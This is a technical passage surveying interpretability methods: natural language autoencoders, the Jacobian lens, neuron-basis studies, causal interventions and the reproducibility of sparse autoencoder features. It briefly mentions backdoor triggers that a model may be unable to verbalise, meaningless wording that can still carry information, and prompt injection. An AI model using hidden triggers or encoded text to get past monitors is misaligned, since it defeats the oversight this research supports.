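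A low score might mean that the feature has no counterpart among human concepts, or that the describer did a poor job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the output towards "John" when the text concerns either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John, because the name is in what the neuron adds to the output and not in the text that activates it. The two inputs, password cracking and the Bible, seem unrelated until they are compared with the output they share.

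A low score may also mean that there is no real unit to describe. A direction picked at random will respond strongly to some passages, and a describer will still look for something they share. Features damaged by absorption are a milder case. A low score is therefore weak evidence of a non-human representation until researchers have tried better describers and have some independent reason to believe that the network uses the structure.

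A description can also score highly and still be wrong. Suppose a neuron responds only to sarcastic mentions of Colorado, and the description is "text about Colorado". The description would do very well in a test against random passages, because they seldom mention Colorado. Only sincere mentions of Colorado would expose the mistake, and somebody would have to suspect that sarcasm mattered before thinking to test them, just as somebody has to think of shiny tubes before testing whether the aeroplane detector responds to them. An unfamiliar feature could therefore get a high score under a familiar name.

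### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on Claude describe a whole activation at once. The model that writes the descriptions is a copy of Claude that receives the activation h in place of one token in its prompt. The model that rebuilds the activation is a copy of Claude's earlier layers. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The score mentioned earlier, which reached 0.6 to 0.8, is

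1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. It measures the fraction of variance that the descriptions account for.

Because the method has no list of labels, it can find things that nobody was looking for. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples.

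The descriptions are readable partly because of how training starts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would track at a given point in the text. This step alone gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without it, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the score kept rising, which shows that meaningless wording can carry information in practice.

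The final systems do not seem to rely much on such codes. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, the scores fell only slightly. So most of the recoverable information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions tend to be right about themes but unreliable about details. For example, one description for a text on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

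Claims about the model's own processing are harder to check. An outside test, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, does not count a description as false merely because it is implausible. If a description mentions dogs when the input is a baking recipe, it is probably wrong, but the model might conceivably be representing dogs.

The size of the missing 20% to 40% depends partly on when training stopped, because the score was still rising, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. Some of it is also unavoidable, because a description has to fit into fewer than 500 tokens. And variance is not the same as importance. The system for Claude Opus 4.6 had lower scores throughout than the systems for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained information that the activations should hold. (The models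 differ in other ways, so this comparison is rough.)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information may be "unverbalizable". Their example is a model trained to change its behaviour in response to a hidden trigger. The model may be unable to put the trigger into words even though other methods can detect it. But such a trigger can be an ordinary phrase, so people may still understand what a model cannot express.

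### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Anthropic's other new method, the Jacobian lens, takes much less compute. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the lens, which measures what an activation makes a model more likely to output, either immediately or later.

To build it, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activation h at one layer would change the activations at the final layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. For example, if raising the third entry of h by 0.01 raises the seventh entry of the final activation by 0.02, the slope for that pair of entries is 2. The table of all such slopes is a Jacobian. They average it over many positions in 1,000 texts, which leaves the effects that hold across contexts. For layer ℓ this gives a single matrix:

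J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

They multiply an activation by this matrix, rescale the result, and apply W_U, the model's own last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The readout is the set of tokens with the highest scores. *J-Space* (2026) reproduces the method on a small open model, Gemma 3, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At layers 22 to 24 of 34, the top word was "spiders", which is not in the prompt and would make no sense as the next word. By layer 25, the readout had shifted to words such as "legs" and "claws".

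The method also assigns each token a direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so unrestricted mixtures of these directions could probably produce any activation. The researchers therefore consider only mixtures of a few token directions, usually up to 25, with no negative coefficients. The J-space is the set of activations that such mixtures can produce. The best mixture explains no more than 10% of an activation's variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

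Even familiar, named concepts lie mostly outside the J-space, which is evidence against treating the other 90% as the model's private, non-human part. The researchers recorded Claude's activation just before it answered the request "Tell me about" a given ordinary concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts to get a vector for that concept. Typically only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance was in the J-space. Yet swapping this small part for another concept's changed Claude's answer far more often than swapping the rest did.

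In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude two tasks using the same past-tense story. When they asked it to predict the next word, it chose a word in the right tense, but "past" did not appear in the readout. When they asked when the events took place, "past" did appear. Claude was using the tense in both cases, but the word entered the J-space only when Claude had to name it.

When the researchers compared the J-space with sparse autoencoder features, they found that most features were outside it, and that these mostly involved syntax and low-level bookkeeping. The lens can also only give single tokens, so it may miss the many human concepts that have no token of their own. For example, it can only give "prompt" and "injection" separately for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads.

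Some readouts make no sense to anyone. This is the normal result in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers do not know whether those layers hold nothing suitable for the lens to read or the lens fails there. Unreadable results are less common in the middle layers, where they might be noise from the averaging, concepts that need several words, or content the researchers failed to recognise. If a network holds representations that people lack, some of them may be among these readouts, but the lens cannot distinguish them from noise. It is also poorly suited to finding them because it describes every activation in words people already use.

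### Whether the tools made networks look unreadable

Researchers turned to dictionaries and lenses largely because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In one small language model, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers usually attribute this to superposition, meaning that features share neurons. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had stopped studying individual neurons too soon.

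Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the boldest version of this argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He helped collect the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 and now thinks that he and others misread it. They had described a car feature that seemed to spread into several dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published example.

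The main new evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, while keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% were in the new version. When Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things more. Superposition predicts that a smaller network should do more mixing, so this is a good test of it.

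According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata also now says that the neuron that responds to cats and cars is responding to a V shape that both share. If he is right, the neuron responds to a single feature that cuts across human categories and that people overlooked for years, and the usual view that two familiar features share the neuron was wrong. The V shape is easy to understand once somebody points it out, so it is a modest example of a learnable representation.

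Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures in language models to a process called recursive generalization. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but the resulting category would look arbitrary to someone who saw only the end. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its range. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

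Some of this change is due to better models and some to better tools. One tool that Cammarata used considered only the text before a token, so it reported unrelated jobs for a neuron associated with the Titanic. Many of these were cases where the next word was "boat". But the percentages also depend on how one counts, as Cammarata acknowledges. They change with how weak an activation one includes and how broadly one defines a job. People are good at finding a connection between almost any two things, so a judgement that two jobs are "related" means little unless we know how often the same judges would relate jobs picked at random.

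The essay describes itself as an informal working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood.

Evidence against superposition is not enough to show that neurons are the right units. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can respond to unrelated things without superposition, for example when a network has room to put all its features at right angles to one another but the features do not line up with the neurons. The curve detectors that sparse autoencoders found in InceptionV1 are also some evidence against neurons as the right units, at least in the early layers of that network.

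*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, is more systematic. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero each time the model ran, which raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. They then grouped the causes and effects of each neuron's activity and found that most neurons have a single role, or one that matters far more than the others.

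Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons by running experiments on them. A judge that saw only a description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

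That last test is the most impressive, since it would be hard to write such text from a vague description. The 95% figure is less impressive, for the same reason as with the imaginary Colorado neuron. All three results are best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really have several meanings.

The claim that few neurons matter at a time has some independent support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objects that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model and leave out its "shared expert", a part that processes every token. Including it raises the share of neurons that Goodfire's rule keeps from about 8% to about 18%.

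In 23 open models, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each token needs if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other families of non-expert models. Larger models therefore need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but anyone tracing a single prediction would have more neurons to examine.

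Shone and Dunlap examine what a neuron adds to the model's running activation, which is always the same vector multiplied by the neuron's current value. They read these vectors with the Jacobian lens and test their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. A fact was usually spread over many neurons, but they generally represented concepts related to it.

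*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tried using such neurons to detect harmful text. The selected neurons usually performed worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although they did better than keyword searches. A neuron with a sensible name can therefore be an incomplete guide to the category its name suggests. The Jacobian lens also limits what the first study can find, because it describes a neuron's output in words. It is least informative about outputs with little connection to any word, and a representation that people lack could well be one of those.

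If Cammarata and Goodfire are right, much of the apparent strangeness of neural networks came from poor tools and early architectures. This would weaken any argument that networks must contain non-human concepts because so many of their neurons are unreadable, but they might still contain such concepts, because a network can combine readable neurons into something unfamiliar. A prediction in the largest Gemma 3 model depends on about 286,000 neurons, and someone could accurately describe each one and still lack a concept for the distinction their combined activity represents.

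## Testing a structure by changing it

Researchers test whether a network uses a structure by changing it while the network is running and measuring how the output changes. They can do this whether or not anyone has interpreted the structure.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Consider again direction 417, the imaginary direction in a network that predicts disease from chest scans. Suppose for simplicity that the layer has three neurons, that the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and that a scan produces the activation h = (3, 4, 2). The scan's score along v is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. To change the score from 5 to some other value t, and leave everything at right angles to v as it was, one computes

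h′ = h + (t − 5)v

Ablation removes the information the score gives the network by setting t to the same reference value for every scan. Pierucci and colleagues warn that a score of zero does not always mean that the structure is absent. If most scans score close to 1, a zero may itself be an unusual signal, so 1 is a better reference than zero. With t set to 1, the ablated activation is (0.6, 0.8, 2).

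Activation patching takes the new value from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Researchers run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. Patching a single direction copies only the score along that direction. If a second scan scores 2, patching from it into the first gives (1.2, 1.6, 2).

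Steering adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever it was before. Adding 2v to the first scan's activation gives (4.2, 5.6, 2), which scores 7.

The usual notation for these experiments comes from the study of causation. Let Z be the score and Y the network's prediction. P(Y | Z = 1) describes the predictions for scans that happen to score 1. Those scans may differ from the rest in many other ways, for example because they come from younger patients. P(Y | do(Z = 1)) describes the predictions when a researcher sets the score to 1 for every scan and leaves the rest of the activation alone. If z is the score that the network computed for itself, Pierucci and colleagues write the tests for ablation and steering as

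P(Y | do(Z = z_ref)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

A difference in output is not enough by itself, because a large change to any part of an activation may disturb a network. Suppose that ablating direction 417 lowers the average predicted probability of disease for 500 scans from 0.62 to 0.35. The researcher then moves each scan's activation along each of 200 random directions, by the same distance as the ablation moved it, which was 4 for the scan above. If these moves change the average probability by a mean of 0.01 and never by more than 0.04, the drop of 0.27 is specific to direction 417. If they typically lower it by 0.25, the experiment has mostly shown that the network is sensitive to any move of that size.

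The comparison is fair only if the distances match. In a layer with thousands of neurons, an activation's score along a random direction is usually small, so erasing that score would hardly change anything.

### Candidates without a meaning

Pierucci and colleagues set three requirements for a structure to count as a candidate non-human representation. Researchers must be able to locate the structure repeatedly across a defined set of contexts. Intervening on it must have specific effects beyond those of matched controls. Attempts to interpret it must give weak or unstable answers while the structure itself remains stable.

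The effects can be as strange as the structure, provided that researchers define them precisely and measure them in the same way each time.

This freedom makes false discoveries easy. Someone who tries 10,000 directions and 50 possible effects makes 500,000 comparisons, and about 500 would pass a one-in-a-thousand test by luck. Pierucci and colleagues therefore want to separate discovery from testing. Researchers may explore freely to choose a structure and an effect, but they must then test that pair on independent data, using a protocol fixed beforehand. They can score the test with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the results if the structure has an effect of its own, divided by their probability if only context and general disruption are at work.

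The third property is the weakest because it depends on how hard people have tried to find an ordinary interpretation. The Llama neuron that promotes "John" in texts about password cracking and the Gospels might have had this property until someone looked at its effect on the output. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a structure with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation, so anything that passes is only a candidate for a non-human representation. They report no confirmed case.

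### Features that do nothing when changed

Even features with obvious meanings can lack the second property. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages with fully known rules. One language consisted of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, so a model has to track how many more expressions it needs to complete the string. The models produced valid strings more than 99% of the time.

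Using a sparse autoencoder, Menon and colleagues found a feature that was active exactly when a string needed one more expression. It looked like part of a counter, so forcing it to a high value should have made the model stop after one more expression. They gave the model unfinished strings that needed one, two, four and eight more expressions, and fixed the feature at its maximum, at zero and at the negative of its maximum. The model added exactly the number needed every time. In a simplified version of English, forcing a feature for adjectives to ten different values also had essentially no visible effect on the mix of parts of speech or on how often the sentences were grammatical.

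The model must track the count somehow, or it could not finish the strings correctly. It apparently does not rely on this feature alone, though the feature could still be one of several that carry the count. Makelov and colleagues mention a similar problem in larger models, where normally inactive components can take over when researchers ablate another component. An ablation with no effect is therefore weaker evidence against a structure than a specific effect is for it.

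Menon and colleagues partly fixed the problem by adding a term to the autoencoder's training loss. They blend the feature values of two similar tokens from a sequence in some proportion, and the term penalises the autoencoder if the model's output is not the two original outputs blended in the same proportion. With this term, raising the adjective feature made nouns more likely to come next, as the grammar requires. But the sentences became much less grammatical when the effect was large. The method also worked only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, where what may come next does not depend on the rest of the sentence. It did not find causal features for the counting task.

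Different interventions on the same feature can also give different results. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found dictionary features for which ablation had exactly zero effect but steering had a strong and specific one. A dictionary entry that is never active would produce this pattern, because ablation has nothing to remove but adding the entry's direction can still change the output. Steering shows what a network would do if a direction were active, which is different from how the network normally uses it.

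### Why steering is unreliable

Steering also has uneven effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality. Researchers can compute a steering vector for each behaviour by taking the model's average activations on answers that show the behaviour minus its average activations on answers that don't. Adding the vector often increases the behaviour on average, but on some questions it has no effect or reduces the behaviour.

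Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two sets of activations were well separated along the line between their averages. The thesis concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. If the representation is curved, for example, adding the same vector to every activation will move some along the curve and others off it.

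When researchers test an unfamiliar structure by intervening on it, the average effect can hide opposite effects on different inputs. An intervention that raises an outcome by 0.3 on 70% of inputs and lowers it by 0.3 on the rest has an average effect of 0.12, which looks like a weak but consistent influence. Researchers therefore need to report how the effect varies across inputs.

The thesis also compared seven styles of prompt for building the vectors. The styles produced clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but these directions worked about equally well. So steering a behaviour with a direction does not show that the model itself uses that direction. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly argues that one can build a useful controller or classifier from dictionary features without establishing what the original model computes.

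### Matching a network to an algorithm

Ablation can show that a structure matters without showing what it does. To test what it does, researchers need a hypothesis about the steps of the computation. Matching outputs cannot confirm that hypothesis, because different steps can produce the same outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the network's, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match too.

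Causal abstraction tests whether a network follows the steps of a proposed algorithm. The algorithm counts as a description of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents this test as a safeguard against "just-so" stories about what happens inside a network.

A standard example is a task with four items, split into two pairs. The answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Another copies the first item and does the rest in a single step. Both always give the same answers, but only the first algorithm has an intermediate variable for whether the first pair matches.

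An interchange intervention tests for that variable. Take the inputs A A B C and D E F F. In A A B C, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". In D E F F, only the second pair matches. If the algorithm runs on A A B C but uses the first-pair result from D E F F, neither pair counts as matching and the answer becomes "yes". The researcher then makes the same swap in the network by running it on D E F F, recording the part of the activation that supposedly holds the first-pair result, and inserting that part while the network processes A A B C. If the network's answer also changes to "yes", it agrees with the algorithm on that trial. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the two agree, and guessing would give about 50% on this task.

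The verdict may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually transform the activation first. They apply a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, swap some of the resulting numbers, and then reverse φ to get an activation the network can use. In distributed alignment search, a computer adjusts φ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. This φ is normally linear, so each transformed number is a score along some direction.

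Causal abstraction does not require the algorithm's variables to have familiar names. A researcher could specify only that a variable takes one of two values, which inputs produce each value, and what the later steps do with it. The method could therefore, in principle, test quite a detailed account of a representation that nobody can interpret.

### When any algorithm fits any network

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ may be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. A perfect match would then be no evidence about how the network works.

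The theorem assumes that one could list all the possible inputs, which is true of text and digital images. It also assumes that, at every layer, different inputs produce different activations and each possible output has some activation that leads to it. The network must also solve the task and have enough neurons, suitably ordered, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.

Roughly, the theorem holds because each input produces a different activation. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore identify which inputs the swapped pieces came from and supply an activation that produces the answer the algorithm would give. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only turns the final activation into an output.

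Sutter and colleagues built such maps from flexible but reversible neural networks and tested them on a small network trained on the task with four items. Linear maps matched the algorithm well in early layers and much less well in the third. Non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer, which removed the difference that had seemed to show where the network stores the verdicts. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

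Sutter and colleagues then used language models of several sizes and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the other name. Non-linear maps matched it perfectly to untrained models of every size. One exception was the algorithm that copies the first item in the four-item task, for which no map did better than about 50%. They attribute this to maps that were still not powerful enough.

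The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. In the language experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training along with the model's own performance, and came close to perfect only at the end. This is what one would expect if the maps were detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they cannot justify it formally, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task. Networks also do not always represent things linearly. In Othello-GPT, a disc's colour is a product of two scores, which a linear map would miss. Researchers who allow only linear maps may therefore overlook the kind of structure that differs most from what humans expect.

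Another option is to measure how complex a map has to be to achieve a match. During the largest language model's training, progressively simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. A match with a simple map is therefore more informative than one with a complex map, but nobody has established how much complexity to allow. Researchers had the same argument about probes, and Sutter and colleagues note that it was never settled.

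A stronger reply is to test each map on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with different names, accuracy was low. Maps that had captured how the model handles names in general should have stayed accurate. The same maps did well on new sentences that reused the old names, so the result depends on the type of new input.

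The theorem does not threaten every intervention. If a researcher fixes a direction in advance and shows that ablating it has a specific effect on new data, no flexible map is available to do the network's work. But this supports only the modest claim that the direction matters, and not an account of the steps in which it takes part. (Philosophers face a related problem, since one can map almost any physical system onto almost any computation.)

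### The patching illusion

Even a single direction can mislead if researchers choose it for its effect. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third value carries the signal. The first also varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

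We can now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines the first two hidden values and leaves out the third. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), so the scores are 5/√2 and 1/√2. The patch multiplies the direction by the difference, 4/√2, and adds the resulting (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1), which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an unpatched input of 5, although the patch never changed the third value, which normally carries the signal. The patch took the difference between the inputs from the first value, which the output ignores, and used it to activate the second, which is otherwise dormant.

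Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the same task of naming the person who receives something. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names in one layer's hidden neurons. Earlier work had found that these neurons contribute little to the task. Patching along the direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. After they took out the part of the direction that later computation ignores, patching removed only 13.5%. Patching all the layer's hidden neurons at once slightly strengthened the preference.

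A direction in the model's running activation, which every layer reads from and adds to, passed the same checks. Patching along it removed 140.7% of the preference for the correct name, so the wrong name scored higher on average. Patching still removed 127.5% after the part of the direction that doesn't affect the relevant later components was taken out.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that inputs naturally cause some variation that later layers ignore, so a good direction may include some of it. To show this, they apply the test to the toy network's third value, which carries the signal. Removing the ignored part of this direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so the test seems to reject the correct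 direction.

This calculation is flawed because patching requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would make the discrepancy larger, but rescaling gives patched values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third value passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both reduce to it. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works, and evidence for the test has to come from larger models.

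Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 experiment are stronger. The patch that removed 46.7% of the preference changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find any structure. Measuring the change as a percentage of log-odds can also exaggerate the effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by about half, but the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues answer this kind of concern by noting that models often divide a job among several components, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise another experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because it trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts.

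The two groups largely agree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching in the running activation changed the answer in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% in the hidden neurons. They dispute whether a direction like the one in the hidden neurons is part of the model's mechanism. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and that a patch could separate them. They think this unlikely, partly because they found similar directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

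The misleading direction in the toy network does not meet the definition of a representation, because no part of it both varies and has an effect. Researchers can check an unfamiliar direction for the same problem by splitting it into the part that affects later layers and the part that does not, then measuring how much each varies over ordinary inputs. This check is especially important when nobody can interpret the direction, because there would be no earlier research to contradict a misleading patch. The GPT-2 result looked suspicious only after researchers had worked out which components handle names.

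## Whether the same structure is found twice and beats chance

A familiar label provides a loose check on a finding. If researchers decide that a feature responds to French text, anyone can predict how it should behave on a French menu or a Spanish newspaper, and an accidental pattern would probably fail those predictions before long. Nobody can make such predictions about a structure without a name, so to find out whether it is more than an accident of their method, researchers have to repeat the search from a different random start and also run it on a control where there is nothing to find.

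### Repeating the search with a different seed

Training a sparse autoencoder begins with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They kept the data and its order the same and changed only the seed.

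The entries of a dictionary have no fixed order, so the researchers paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to make the average similarity as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder direction and its decoder direction both led to the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

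Only 42% of the 32,768 features passed. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30% passed. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a given dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a detection test. Its average cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A good label therefore doesn't guarantee that a second run will find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

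Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears. About 52% of features appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% appeared in at most 5% of them. Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely they are active. Many unstable features responded to fragments of words.

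Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupy much the same part of the activation space. Two surveyors can likewise describe positions in the same field using different directions, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west. To test whether sparse autoencoders do this, the researchers made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Separate runs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

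They accept that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model. The shared part of GPT-2's activation space is also large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole, so some overlap between runs is unsurprising. Still, someone who fails to find an unnamed direction in a second run should check whether that run found the same plane or larger subspace. Researchers can locate and ablate a whole subspace even if no single direction in it is special.

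### Making the runs agree

Some researchers think the instability is largely avoidable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want consistency to become a standard test of sparse autoencoders. They chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results, and report a score of 0.80 for the TopK type, which keeps only the k largest feature values for each activation. This score is the average cosine between matched features, so many pairs could still fall below the 0.7 cut-off. For example, if 60% of pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the other 40% had 0.53, the average would be 0.80.

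The studies disagree about which type of dictionary is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the standard ReLU type, but ReLU was more consistent on GPT-2 in tests by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues. Gerasimov and colleagues found that under 1% of ReLU features were unstable, though the reconstructions were worse. Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries contained many rarely active features, which lowered their average consistency.

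Rare features are generally harder to reproduce. Among the TopK features that Song and colleagues examined, the rarest had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, and the most common had 0.96. This is a problem for anyone looking for unfamiliar representations, because a real but rare distinction may fail a test of repeatability.

More training data can bring a dictionary's features closer to those of a larger run, even when reconstruction barely improves. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million activations with ones trained on 500 million. The small runs reconstructed activations nearly as well as the large ones. But for one type of dictionary, only 2% of features closely matched the large run's at 5 million activations, rising to 29% at 50 million. Features that matched weakly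 could be unrelated. In one pair with a middling cosine similarity, one feature responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

Even these figures may be too high, because agreement between runs is weak evidence if they started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the features have the same position in both dictionaries, such as entry 1507 in each. This would hardly ever happen by chance among thousands of entries, so the runs probably shared their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, also started from the same seed. They suspect that this explains another group's success in matching Gemma Scope features between layers.

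Several newer methods are designed to make independent runs agree, for example by tying dictionary entries to real data points. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new dictionary starting from them. The new dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. This is a sensible way to choose features for study because nothing forced the original runs to agree, so their agreement is stronger evidence about the network than agreement imposed by a method.

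### No preferred size of dictionary

Researchers normally use one dictionary size across repeated runs, but they have to choose that size. They usually hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's canonical units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines these units as unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units).

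One study compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smallest dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so that dictionary was incomplete.

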